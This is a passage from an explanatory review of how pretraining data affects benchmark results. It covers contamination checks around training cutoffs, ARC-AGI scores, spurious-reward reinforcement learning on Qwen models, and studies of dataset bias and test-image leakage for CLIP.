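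Since the questions stayed the same, memorised answers are an unlikely explanation. The newer models had mainly become better at multiple choice. The Pythia models, an older family, all scored no better than chance on MMLU, even with five examples in the prompt to show what a multiple-choice question looks like. After the extra practice, Pythia matched two newer families trained with similar amounts of computation, so the apparent gap in few-shot ability was largely due to earlier practice.

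### The date comparison on newer models

Researchers have since repeated the date comparison on much stronger models, and most found no drop on newer material. *Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to write 1,643 questions based on theorems from mathematics and physics papers published over 26 months. It tested eight models, including o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1. On average, they were 2.2 percentage points more accurate on questions from papers published after their training cutoff (the date their training data end). One possible reason is that the later papers contained easier results.

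Several tests of professional or technical skill also show no clear drop on newer material. In *ORQA* (2026), which tests occupational knowledge, 14 of 15 models did at least as well on items from after their cutoff as on earlier ones, though GPT-5.4 had only three such later items. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) found no consistent decline on recent exams. *InteractBench* (2026), which tested models including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro on competitive programming, found no sudden drop at any release year. *FIRE-Bench* (2026) asked agents to rediscover published scientific findings. On easy tasks, an agent based on GPT-5 scored 61.8 for findings from before its cutoff and 61.6 for later ones. On later findings, it did somewhat worse on medium tasks and somewhat better on hard ones, but the margins of error were wide.

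Accuracy did fall after the training cutoff when the test asked about facts, which a model could have learned by reading. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) used 208 questions about events with a known date of resolution. GPT-5.2 was right on 77.8% of those resolved before its cutoff and 51.4% of those resolved later. *HALLMARK* (2026) tests whether models can spot invented citations. Four models, including GPT-5.1, wrongly rejected genuine papers at a rate 35 to 62 percentage points higher when the papers were recent. An earlier benchmark of updated facts, *AntiLeakBench* (2024), also found that most models did worse after their cutoff, even though it built all its questions the same way.

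The wording of a question can hide this effect. Zhang and colleagues took abstracts from 400 of their papers and blanked out key terms. Three models that had shown no overall decline on the theorem questions now scored 0.7 to 2.3 points lower on the newer papers. Zhang and colleagues also had a model reword programming problems on which GPT-4 and GPT-4o had shown a clear decline after their cutoffs. The same solutions still worked, but the decline largely disappeared. The researchers therefore warn that the lack of a decline doesn't rule out contamination.

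Other errors can push the result in the same direction. *Knowledge Synthesis Review Framework* (2026) found that GPT-5 extracted information more accurately from articles published after its cutoff (86.7%) than from the whole collection (80.0%), probably because the newer articles had a more uniform layout. The stated cutoff can also be misleading. *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026) points out that it usually applies only to pretraining, and developers may add newer material in later training. Gemini 3.1 Pro came out in February 2026 with a cutoff of January 2025, so its training data could have included a physics exam from July 2025.

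Even a perfect comparison of old and new questions from the same task would not detect task contamination. A student who has worked through twenty years of medical exams should do about as well on this year's exam as on last year's, and so should a model trained on those exams. Li and Flanigan's newer datasets often introduced a new task, whereas these later studies mostly compare old and new questions from one task. Their results show that current models don't depend on having seen the particular questions, but not how many examples of the task the models needed to perform as well as they do.

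### Solutions that nobody had written down

Recall cannot explain how a model solves a problem that nobody has solved before, because the training data cannot contain a solution to copy. In 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, as OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) notes. The conjecture dates from the 1970s and concerns networks of points joined by lines. The conjecture is that if removing any one line never splits a connected part of the network in two, some collection of loops together uses every line exactly twice.

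The training data could have contained thousands of related proofs, partial results on the same conjecture and methods for attacking similar ones. Human mathematicians also rely on such knowledge, so this doesn't make the proof less original. But proving a theorem is not a few-shot test, because the model doesn't learn a new task from a handful of labelled examples. The proof shows that a model can go beyond the solutions in its training data, without showing how little training it needs to learn an unfamiliar kind of task.

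The ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, described in *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), test few-shot learning more directly. Each puzzle gives a few pairs of coloured grids, typically three, in which an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver must infer the rule and apply it to a new grid, and gets two attempts. Every puzzle has a different rule, and at least two ordinary people solved each one in trials.

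*ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0% in May 2025, but treats any score below 5% as noise. By November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra had raised the best score to 95.8%, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz.

Leaked answers are unlikely to explain this rise. ARC Prize keeps 120 of its puzzles fully private and uses them for the final scores in its annual competition. The 2025 winner solved 24.03% of them. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the next winner reached 91.25% and that four teams passed 85%, all with systems that can run offline. An earlier system, described in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026), scored 76.1% on public puzzles that its developers had used for tuning and 72.9% on puzzles they had not seen. Memorising the public puzzles would have produced a larger gap.

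### Practice on similar puzzles

Chollet and colleagues, who run the competition, nevertheless think that training on similar puzzles has helped the models. When they gave Gemini 3 Deep Think grids of plain numbers, its written reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". ARC puzzles use those colours for those numbers, but the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. The model had evidently learned a lot about ARC in training. Chollet and colleagues cannot tell how much this raised its score, or whether Google deliberately trained it on such puzzles.

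Competitors openly prepare for the format. The 2025 winner used a lot of artificially generated training data. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87.22 on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. Its agents write and test small programs that transform the grids, and one of the submissions used weights trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts.

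At the other extreme, a network called CompressARC has no pretraining at all. It starts from random weights for every puzzle and learns only from that puzzle's grids. It solved 4% of ARC-AGI-2 and 20–34% of the easier first version. The examples alone can therefore be enough for some puzzles, but the much higher scores came from systems that brought a great deal of earlier training to them. (They also used far larger networks and more computation, so pretraining need not explain the whole difference.)

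Whether ARC-AGI-2 is a case of task contamination depends on what counts as a task. It is one if the task is "solve a grid puzzle", since the best systems have probably seen a great many, but not if each rule is a separate task, because the rule of a private puzzle is new and the model has to infer it from about three examples. The experiments by Raventós and colleagues with linear functions suggest how both can be true. Their transformer learned to fit new functions from the prompt because it had been trained on tens of thousands of others. Training on many puzzles may likewise produce an ability to infer new rules, but perhaps only rules built from familiar elements, such as counting, symmetry and moving objects.

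If secret test puzzles resemble the public ones, they can't show how far a model's ability extends. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) argues that private tests should differ in kind from anything public. The new version of the benchmark consists of small games with no stated rules or goal, so a model has to learn from the results of its own moves rather than from labelled examples.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 have also risen quickly. GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September 2026, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra later reached 100% with a special test setup. OpenAI tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score by changing the setup to let the model keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories, so its low initial score was partly due to how the test handled its memory.

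Frieder's system for these games scored 75.56 without training any weights on the test games. Its agents tried moves, tested guesses about the rules and saved the confirmed ones in files. The system must therefore have learned each game's rules largely by playing it, although the model may have learned how to investigate an unfamiliar game from many others in its training.

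## Why does the same reinforcement learning improve one model family and not another?

The same reinforcement learning can have different effects because it mostly strengthens abilities and habits that a model already has, and these differ between model families. In 2025, training with random rewards raised a Qwen model's mathematics score almost as much as training with correct rewards, but it did little for Llama and OLMo models or lowered their scores. Researchers disagree about what made Qwen different. It may have seen the test problems or learned to work through problems in code during pretraining, or it may already have been better at mathematics.

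### Training on a single problem

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes several answers to a problem, and the program gives each a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the rewarded answers more likely. In GRPO, the algorithm behind most of the results below, the size and direction of the adjustment depend on an answer's advantage:

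Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

If 4 of 16 answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, reported that training on a single problem raised a model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, from 36.0% to 73.6%. The model was Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small open model from 2024 that specialises in mathematics. Training it on 1,209 problems, including that one, also gave 73.6%.

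Another effective problem asks how fast the wind must blow for the pressure on a sail to reach 32 pounds. The last step is to take the cube root of 2,048, which is about 12.7, though the answer key incorrectly gives 12.8. Before any training, the model answered 12.7 in 57.8% of its attempts. Training on this problem alone raised the MATH-500 score to as much as 74.0%, though the model is unlikely to have learned much new mathematics from a problem it could almost solve.

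The training on one problem was also extensive. The model made 1,024 attempts at it in each step, and the best results came after nearly 2,000 steps, or about two million attempts.

Wang and colleagues then replaced the sail problem's answer with a wrong one, 929725, and MATH-500 accuracy still reached 64.4%. The training objective included a term that encourages varied output, and training with this term alone, without rewards, raised accuracy to 63.4%. So about 27 points of improvement required no information about correct answers.

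Part of the explanation is that, before reinforcement learning, the model often failed to give a usable answer. When asked for the roots of an equation, for example, it repeated "Highlight" and never gave a solution. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to the model learning to present its answers properly, whether they trained it on one problem or 1,209, although training on the sail problem produced clear gains beyond those from better presentation.

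Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct improved much less, from 40.8% to 45.8% with the sail problem and to 43.2% with all 1,209 problems, so its small gain wasn't due to a lack of training problems. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on one well-chosen mathematics problem can also improve a model's performance in physics, chemistry and biology, which again suggests that the training brings out existing abilities.

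### Rewards decided by chance

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) went further and used rewards that had little or nothing to do with the right answer. Their main model was the larger Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training.

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer before training | 27.1 |
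| The correct answer, with only one training problem | 26.0 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Chance: every answer had a 50% probability of a reward | 21.4 |
| Any answer inside the required box | 13.8 |

OLMo2-7B improved clearly only with correct rewards. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct improved only with rewards that carried some information about the correct answer. Shao and colleagues also repeated the one-problem training on ten models. The Qwen models improved, but most of the others did not.

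Some of Qwen's gain may reflect an unusually low starting score. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that, without any training, an irrelevant prompt improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4% over its default prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a model trained by reinforcement learning should at least beat the original model's score with ordinary few-shot prompting.

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem with the chat template, the fixed text that marks who is speaking. The template substantially lowered Qwen's accuracy before reinforcement learning, and much of the gain from that training only brought the model back to its score without the template. But Llama's score did not rise in the same way under the same training, so it remains unclear what Qwen could draw on that Llama could not.

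### Had Qwen seen the test problems?

Wu and colleagues think Qwen had memorised many of the problems. They gave models the first 60% of each problem and checked whether the models could write the rest word for word. For one problem they gave an even shorter opening, "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Qwen2.5-7B completed the question exactly, with "2²⁴ a perfect nth power?", and then solved it correctly, while Llama3.1-8B made up a different question.

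| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B: exact completions | Llama3.1-8B: exact completions |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC (a school competition) | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 (a harder competition) | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also correctly answered 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.4% for Llama. These results are hard to explain without contamination, since nobody can deduce the exact wording of a question from its beginning. The model's failure on the two newest tests fits this explanation, because they appeared after its training.

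Completing a problem shows that the model had seen it, but not that memorised answers caused the gains from random rewards. Shao and colleagues' results on two AIME tests provide some evidence that they did. On AIME 2024, random rewards added 10.2 points and correct rewards added 15.3. On AIME 2025, the rewards not based on the correct answer changed accuracy by only −0.4 to 4.5 points, and correct rewards had a clear advantage. Each test has 30 problems, so one problem changes accuracy by 3.3 points.

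To rule out memorised answers, Wu and colleagues generated random arithmetic problems with 5 or 10 steps. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems of each length and tested it on 300 others. With correct rewards, it improved steadily and eventually did better than the best of 16 attempts by the original model. Random rewards gave no reliable improvement, and rewarding wrong answers instead of right ones quickly ruined its performance.

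Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination, not mathematical strength, explains the effect of spurious rewards. The arithmetic test shows that strength alone isn't enough, but it doesn't rule out explanations other than contamination. Its problems are long calculations with no story, diagram or theorem, and the reward ranged from 0 to 1 depending on how close the answer was to the correct number. A way of working that helps with competition problems might be useless for these calculations, and then strengthening it wouldn't help either.

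### A habit of writing code

Shao and colleagues identified one such method, which is to write Python code. Qwen2.5-Math-7B did this in 65% of its MATH-500 answers. It had no means of running the code, so it predicted the output itself, often to many decimal places. Its answers were right 60.9% of the time with code and 28.0% without. After training with spurious rewards, it used code in about 90% or more of its answers.

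Better answers might tend to contain code without the code improving them, so Shao and colleagues also induced the habit of writing code by making each model begin with "Let's solve this using Python."

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy with the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 36.2% | 60.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.4% | 64.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.6% | 22.2% |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 36.8% | 15.2% |
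| OLMo2-7B | 9.0% | 7.8% |

No weights changed, so the sentence must have brought out an ability that the two Qwen2.5-Math models already had. Both learned from the same pretraining corpus. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B comes from the same developer and is about as large as Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but code made it worse. The difference therefore more likely comes from the mathematical training data than from the size or general design of Qwen models.

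The habit of writing Python explains only part of the improvement. When Shao and colleagues rewarded boxed answers only if the response contained no Python, the gain disappeared. But under the same restriction, rewarding particular wrong answers worked as well as before on MATH-500 and still helped on harder tests, though less. Something besides the model's use of code must therefore have improved too. One possibility is that the model repeated itself less.

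Qwen2.5-Math-7B's tendency to use code is also hard to separate from contamination. The model remained accurate when the numbers in familiar problems changed, which memorised answers can't explain, but it stopped using code when the same questions were rewritten with a different story. Shao and colleagues suspect that its pretraining data contained many mathematics problems with solutions in code. The model would then have been trained on the task as well as on some of the test items, much like the language models whose pretraining data already included the tasks in few-shot prompts.

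### How random rewards could strengthen a habit

Random rewards should have no net effect, because they are as likely to make an answer more probable as less probable. Shao and colleagues attribute the improvement they observed to clipping, which limits how far GRPO can change the model in one round of training.

The algorithm divides each token's new probability by its old one. With the usual setting of 0.2, it ignores rewards that would raise the probability further once this ratio exceeds 1.2, or lower it further once the ratio falls below 0.8. Adjustments in the opposite direction still count, so on average a ratio outside these limits moves back towards them.

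This favours tokens that were already likely. If a token's old probability is 0.5, the limits are 0.4 and 0.6, and the algorithm can correct it upwards or downwards. If the old probability is 0.85, the limits are 0.68 and 1.02. No probability can exceed 1, so the upper limit never applies and the algorithm can only correct it upwards. Wu and colleagues use the same argument to explain how random rewards could bring out memorised answers.

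In Shao and colleagues' experiments, training without clipping did not reproduce the steady gain within 650 steps, although accuracy in individual runs rose or fell by chance. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, used the same model and training problems but found nearly the opposite, that accuracy often improved without clipping and sometimes declined with it.

They also calculated that the ordinary adjustments were at least 17 times larger than the correction clipping made to them. This is weaker evidence than the training runs, because random adjustments tend to cancel over many steps, while even a small bias can add up. According to Chen and colleagues, the two groups used different prompts, and Qwen2.5-Math is very sensitive to the choice of prompt.

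### Does a stronger model benefit more?

Chen and colleagues argue that the important difference between models is how well they already solve the training problems. Suppose a model writes G answers to a problem and n of them are right. Correct rewards give the right answers a total advantage of n(G − n)/G, before dividing by the standard deviation. With random rewards, that total averages zero and has a variance of n(G − n)/(4G).

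For 16 answers, the variance is 1 if 8 are right and about 0.44 if 14 are right. Random rewards therefore disturb the stronger model less, which fits the smoother training that Chen and colleagues observed. But the formula is symmetric, so a model with 2 right answers has the same variance as one with 14. Chen and colleagues also have a result that distinguishes rewards for wrong answers from missing rewards for right ones, and it favours stronger models. The average signal is still zero, so the theory better explains why random rewards might do little harm to a strong model than why they would improve it.

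Their experiments are more persuasive. They used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model further trained on solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger reasoning model. Random rewards without clipping raised its MATH-500 accuracy from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before training became unstable and accuracy collapsed. With clipping, the Llama model improved about as much as Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not improve similarly, even though it may be contaminated.

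Qwen2.5-Math-7B hardly improved when trained on problems from past AIME competitions, but the Llama model and QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model, did improve. This result supports the idea that a model has to be good enough at the training problems to benefit from them.

Neither of these stronger models is a good control for contamination. Chen and colleagues say that the Llama model's base and teacher both show signs of contamination on MATH-500, and QwQ-32B comes from Qwen's developer. They add that the problems they trained on were probably absent from Qwen2.5-Math's data, but Wu and colleagues' objection is about the test problems. Still, a Llama model can evidently benefit from random rewards after enough earlier training on worked solutions, so the weak response of other Llama models is not a fixed property of the Llama design.

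Chen and colleagues also tested whether entropy, a measure of how varied a model's answers are, explains the gains. Some methods reduce entropy to make a model more confident. In their runs with random rewards, entropy fell with clipping and rose without it, and accuracy could improve in both cases, so lower entropy can't be the general cause of the gains. On harder problems, a model could also become more confident without becoming more accurate.

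### Looking for memorised answers inside the network

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares Qwen2.5-Math-7B before and after training with spurious rewards. On MATH-500, the correct answers became more predictable to the model, while the text as a whole became less predictable. In Llama and OLMo models, both the answers and the text became less predictable. Yan and colleagues take this as a sign that Qwen was retrieving stored answers in a way that weakened its general command of language.

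They traced the effect mainly to layers 18 to 20. On a set of MATH-500 problems they classed as leaked, the trained model scored 98% and the original 78%. Restoring part of these three layers to their original weights reduced the trained model's accuracy to 86%, removing 12 of the 20 points gained. The same change did not affect accuracy on LiveMathBench, the newer test that Qwen could not complete from memory.

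In another experiment, they trained a detector to recognise when the model was probably relying on memory, and weakened the relevant neurons only in those cases. The detector flagged 79 of the 128 MATH-500 problems that the model had got right only after training. It flagged none of the 100 LiveMathBench problems or the 30 AIME 2025 problems. With the neurons weakened in the flagged cases, 19 of the 128 MATH-500 answers became wrong.

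These experiments show that the layers matter for the gains, but the case for memorisation depends partly on how Yan and colleagues chose their examples. They counted a MATH-500 problem as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. This criterion would also include problems that the model newly solved by writing code or by starting to put its answer in a box. Yan and colleagues also treat another test, Minerva Math, as contaminated, although Wu and colleagues found that Qwen could complete only 0.4% of its problems when given the first 60% of each.

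Most of the new correct answers also stayed correct when the neurons were weakened. The intervention was only partial, so some of these answers may still have come from memory. On LiveMathBench, accuracy rose slightly, and the same problems improved whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. Yan and colleagues suggest that this improvement came from better formatting and existing abilities, not memorised answers.

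### One base model is not enough

In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of faulty rewards and concluded that the cause of the gains was still an open question. The explanations are partly compatible, since a model that has seen many competition problems with worked solutions will probably remember some answers, acquire useful habits and become better at mathematics. Separating these effects would require pretraining the same model with and without the suspected data, which none of these studies did.

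The disagreement doesn't change the practical lesson that a gain on one base model isn't enough to show that a training method works in general. Qwen's progress on fresh arithmetic problems suggests that reinforcement learning can teach a model something beyond what spurious rewards bring out. But Qwen's MATH-500 score alone can't show whether a new method did that or only brought out what the model had learned in pretraining. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used Qwen.

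Model families also differ in how well they tolerate errors in the rewards. One study in the review reversed the rewards for 40% of the training questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without errors. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed. Someone who tested only Qwen might conclude that the algorithm itself is robust to wrong rewards.

Gupta and Joshi recommend testing new methods on more than one model family and on problems written after the models' training data cutoff. They also recommend training the same model with random rewards and with rewards for format alone, as controls. If a new method barely beats these controls, its reward signal may have contributed very little.

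## How can the dependence be traced when the pretraining data are open?

If the pretraining data are open, researchers can compare them with other datasets, search them for test items, or remove part of them and retrain the model. Comparing and searching take little compute, but they show only that datasets differ or that the pretraining data contain test items. Retraining can show that particular data caused a result. In experiments with CLIP, removing the training images most similar to a test set of sketches lowered accuracy by about 5 points. Removing nearly all drawings and paintings from the training data cut accuracy on such images by more than half.

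### Guessing which dataset an item came from

In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) applied Torralba and Efros's test, in which a program guesses which dataset a photograph came from, to three much larger collections: YFCC, Conceptual Captions and DataComp, which draws on Common Crawl. They trained a network on a million images from each and tested it on 10,000 others from each. The network chose the correct dataset 84.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% expected by chance. Twenty people with a background in machine learning, who could browse the labelled training images for as long as they liked, averaged 45.4%.

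As a control, Liu and He randomly divided images from YFCC into three "datasets". A network could memorise each image's group when there were few images, but it did no better than guessing on new ones. The 84.7% accuracy therefore reflects real differences between the collections.

*Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (Zeng, Yin and Liu, 2024) looked for these differences by removing information from the images and training a new classifier on what was left.

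| What the classifier received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original images | 82.0% |
| Outlines of the objects | 73.2% |
| A map of which type of object is where | 69.8% |
| A one-sentence caption written by a model | 63.8% |
| The average colour of the image | 48.5% |

A classifier that received only outlines reached 73.2% accuracy, so the datasets differ in much more than colour or image compression. But the table doesn't show how much shape, subject and colour each contribute, because the outline of an elephant also reveals the picture's subject. Further analysis found more outdoor scenes with people in YFCC and many digital graphics in DataComp. YFCC's images are also darker, and the classifier that received only the average colour recognised them much more easily than the others.

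The same test works on web text from C4, RefinedWeb and FineWeb, which all come from Common Crawl and went through similar filters. In *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (Mansour and Heckel, 2024), a small language model trained to tell the three apart was right 74.8% of the time, where guessing gives 33.3%. With only C4 and FineWeb to choose from, it was right 87.4% of the time. Removing line breaks, lists and other formatting reduced this to 72.4%, and a method that only counted words reached 63.5%. Two machine learning researchers averaged 63% on the full text.

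These differences also pass into trained models. Mansour and Heckel generated text with three published models, each pretrained on a different web dataset. A classifier trained only on the original datasets matched the generated text to the right dataset 89.2% of the time, compared with 89.8% for the original text. Zeng and colleagues trained an image generator on each of their three collections, and a new classifier could tell the generators' pictures apart with 77.6% accuracy. These results are not very surprising, since such models are trained to imitate their data. They also don't show that any of the models became worse at a particular task.

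### Why a difference may not matter

A classifier can use any feature that differs between datasets, whether or not the target task depends on it. DCLM-Baseline, another web-text dataset, often has blank lines between sentences because of the program that extracted its text. The blank lines make the dataset easy to recognise, but they probably have little effect on how well a model answers questions about history.

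Mansour and Heckel pretrained seven small models, each on a different web dataset, and measured their perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. On new text from DCLM-Baseline, the model trained on that dataset had a perplexity of 32.3, while the other six ranged from 45.4 to 57.2. On encyclopedia articles, all seven were between 44.6 and 49.0, and the DCLM model was exactly in the middle. On a broad mixture that included code, Reddit posts and academic writing, the DCLM model was again the best. The same pretraining dataset can therefore give a clear advantage on one kind of text and make little difference on another.

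Similarly, Liu and He's image classifier could tell YFCC, Conceptual Captions and the Wikipedia collection apart with 83.9% accuracy. Yet Entezari et al. found that, with full training sets, pretraining on any of the three gave nearly the same accuracy in recognizing everyday objects.

Two datasets can also be almost impossible to tell apart and still differ in a way that matters. Suppose they are identical except that 1% of the documents in one are about mathematics and the other has none. Even the best possible classifier would be right only 50.5% of the time, since nearly every document could have come from either. But a model might learn to solve equations from the first dataset and not from the second. Mansour and Heckel acknowledge a related limitation, that their method works poorly on datasets that mix the same sources in different proportions.

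### Searching for copies of test items

When OpenAI's researchers introduced CLIP in 2021, they searched its training images for copies of the test images from 35 datasets and found a median overlap of 2.2%. To estimate the effect of these copies, they compared accuracy on each full test set with accuracy on the images that had no copy. The difference was rarely more than 0.1 percentage points, and at most 0.6.

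Even a large overlap may raise a score only slightly. In one dataset, where the task was to name the country where a photograph was taken, 21.5% of the images had copies in the training data, but this overlap raised the score by an estimated 0.2 points. The copies' captions often didn't mention the place, so CLIP had trained on the photographs without the answers.

The copies may also be unusually easy or hard. In a set of video frames, accuracy appeared to be about 20 points lower on the copies than on the rest, but many of the frames counted as copies were black frames between scenes, which no model could classify.

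Ramos, Ramos and Garcia (2025), in *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets*, searched more recent training data, including about 400 million images from LAION. They used CLIP to turn every image into a vector and looked for the training images closest to each test image. They counted two images as identical if the cosine similarity of their vectors was at least 0.98, and as nearly identical if it was between 0.95 and 0.98. By this measure, 4.6% of the test images in ImageNet and 10.7% in OpenImages had a match in LAION.

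They then took a CLIP model pretrained on LAION and measured how well it classified ImageNet's validation images from the class names alone.

| Test images | Number | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 50,000 | 54.2% |
| Nearly identical to a LAION image | 2,281 | 67.7% |
| Random control set of the same size | 2,281 | 54.8% |
| Identical to a LAION image | 271 | 60.2% |
| Random control set of the same size | 271 | 53.5% |

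Accuracy on the nearly identical images was 12.8 points higher than on the control set. But excluding them lowered the overall score by only 0.6 points, because they make up less than 5% of the test set.

The control set shows that the gap is too large to be an accident of drawing 2,281 images. The copies may not have caused it, though, because images with near-copies on the web may be easier to classify anyway. A standard product photograph of a kettle is easier to classify than a photograph of one in a cluttered kitchen. The identical images had a smaller advantage than the nearly identical ones, although memorisation should help most with exact copies. But with only 271 identical images, the margin of error is about 6 points either way. The order was reversed when the task was to find the right caption for a picture. Identical images then had an advantage of about 11 points over the control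 set, while nearly identical ones had an advantage of about 3 points, which was within the variation between repeated runs.

Copies can also lower a score if their labels conflict. Ramos and colleagues found 778 ImageNet validation images that also appeared in ImageNet's training set under a different label. A ResNet-50 trained on that set classified 29.2% of them correctly, compared with 80.4% of all validation images. Some of these images probably fit two classes and would be hard to classify even without a copy. But the low accuracy suggests that the network had learned the training label, and it correctly classified all 11 identical images whose labels agreed.

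This kind of search also misses many copies. Ramos and colleagues chose strict thresholds to avoid false matches. In a trial, their method found every unaltered copy but only 16% of those they had cropped, rotated, recoloured or otherwise altered. A low count is therefore weak evidence that a model never saw the test images.

### Removing similar images and training again

Researchers can test whether training images similar to the test images cause a high score by removing them and pretraining the model again. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues did this for CLIP in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023). CLIP recognises sketches and other artistic versions of objects much better than models trained on ImageNet do.

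The first results suggested that similarity between the training and test images was very important. CLIP correctly classified up to 69% of the test sketches that had a duplicate in its training data, but only 35% of those without a close match. Removing the 100 million training images least similar to the test images, about half the dataset, hardly affected accuracy.

For the main experiment, they found the image in ImageNet's training set that was most similar to each test image, then deleted every LAION image that was even more similar to that test image. After this, LAION resembled the test set no more closely than ImageNet did. For the sketches, this removed 8.3 million of 201 million images, and accuracy fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. For ImageNet-R, a set of varied artistic versions of objects, it removed 5.7 million, and accuracy fell from 72.9% to 69.5%.

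A model trained only on ImageNet, with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs, would be expected to score about 14% on the sketches. Mayilvahanan and colleagues therefore concluded that CLIP's success was not mainly due to training images that closely resembled the test images. The 34-point difference in accuracy between sketches with and without close matches in the training data was much larger than the effect of removing those matches.

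A year later, several of the same researchers challenged this conclusion in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024). They found that the reduced dataset still contained about 11 million drawings, paintings and other renditions. Deleting a sketch of a dog because it resembles a test image leaves sketches of cats and horses in the dataset, and a model can learn from those what sketches look like.

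This time they tried to remove the whole domain. They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as photographs, renditions or ambiguous, and trained classifiers to sort the rest. They then selected 57 million photographs and 16 million renditions, and trained CLIP models on three datasets of equal size.

| 57 million pretraining images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
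| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| A random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

The first two rows give the clearest comparison, because the random sample also contains many ambiguous images. Replacing less than a quarter of the photographs with renditions raised accuracy on renditions by 23 points and hardly changed accuracy on photographs. Leaving out renditions caused about the same relative loss for datasets of 4 million to 57 million images. Much of CLIP's apparent ability to handle an unfamiliar style therefore came from training on that style. Similarly, on few-shot benchmarks, pretraining on a similar domain often mattered more than pretraining on the exact classes.

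The model trained only on photographs still got 17.8% of the renditions right, which suggests some ability to generalise. But the researchers set the classifiers so that about 98% of the images they accepted as photographs were photographs, which could leave about a million other images among the 57 million. Without those other images, accuracy might be even lower.

All these models classified images from the class names alone, so the losses might be smaller with a few labelled sketches of each class.

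### Estimating the influence of each class

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *A Data-Based Perspective on Transfer Learning*, estimated how each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes affects a target task. Many classes are so similar that removing them one at a time reveals little. A network trained without beagles, for example, will learn nearly the same features from ImageNet's other dog breeds.

Jain and colleagues instead trained 7,540 networks, each on a random half of the classes, and adapted all of them to the target task. The influence of class C on a test image t is

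influence(C, t) = mean of f(t) with C − mean of f(t) without C

Here f(t) is the probability that an adapted network gives to the correct answer for t. Suppose the networks pretrained with ostriches give an average probability of 0.70 to the answer "bird" for a certain photograph of a bird, and the others give 0.64. The influence of the ostrich class on that photograph is then 0.06. Because the halves are random, both groups of networks were pretrained on roughly the same mixture of other classes, so the effects of those classes largely cancel out.

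Some classes had a negative influence. For example, networks often mistook one photograph of a dog for a horse, but those pretrained without ImageNet's "sorrel horse" class classified it correctly more often. Jain and colleagues then removed the classes with the most negative average influence, pretrained new networks on the rest and adapted them with a linear probe. The table compares the accuracy of these networks with that of networks pretrained on all of ImageNet and networks pretrained only on the classes whose names were related to the target classes.

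| Target | All of ImageNet | Without the harmful classes | Related classes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog breeds | 83.4% | 87.6% | 87.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 81.2% | 83.6% | 75.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 59.4% | 61.5% | 55.2% |
| Cars | 39.6% | 40.6% | 21.7% |
| Flowers | 82.9% | 82.9% | not tested |

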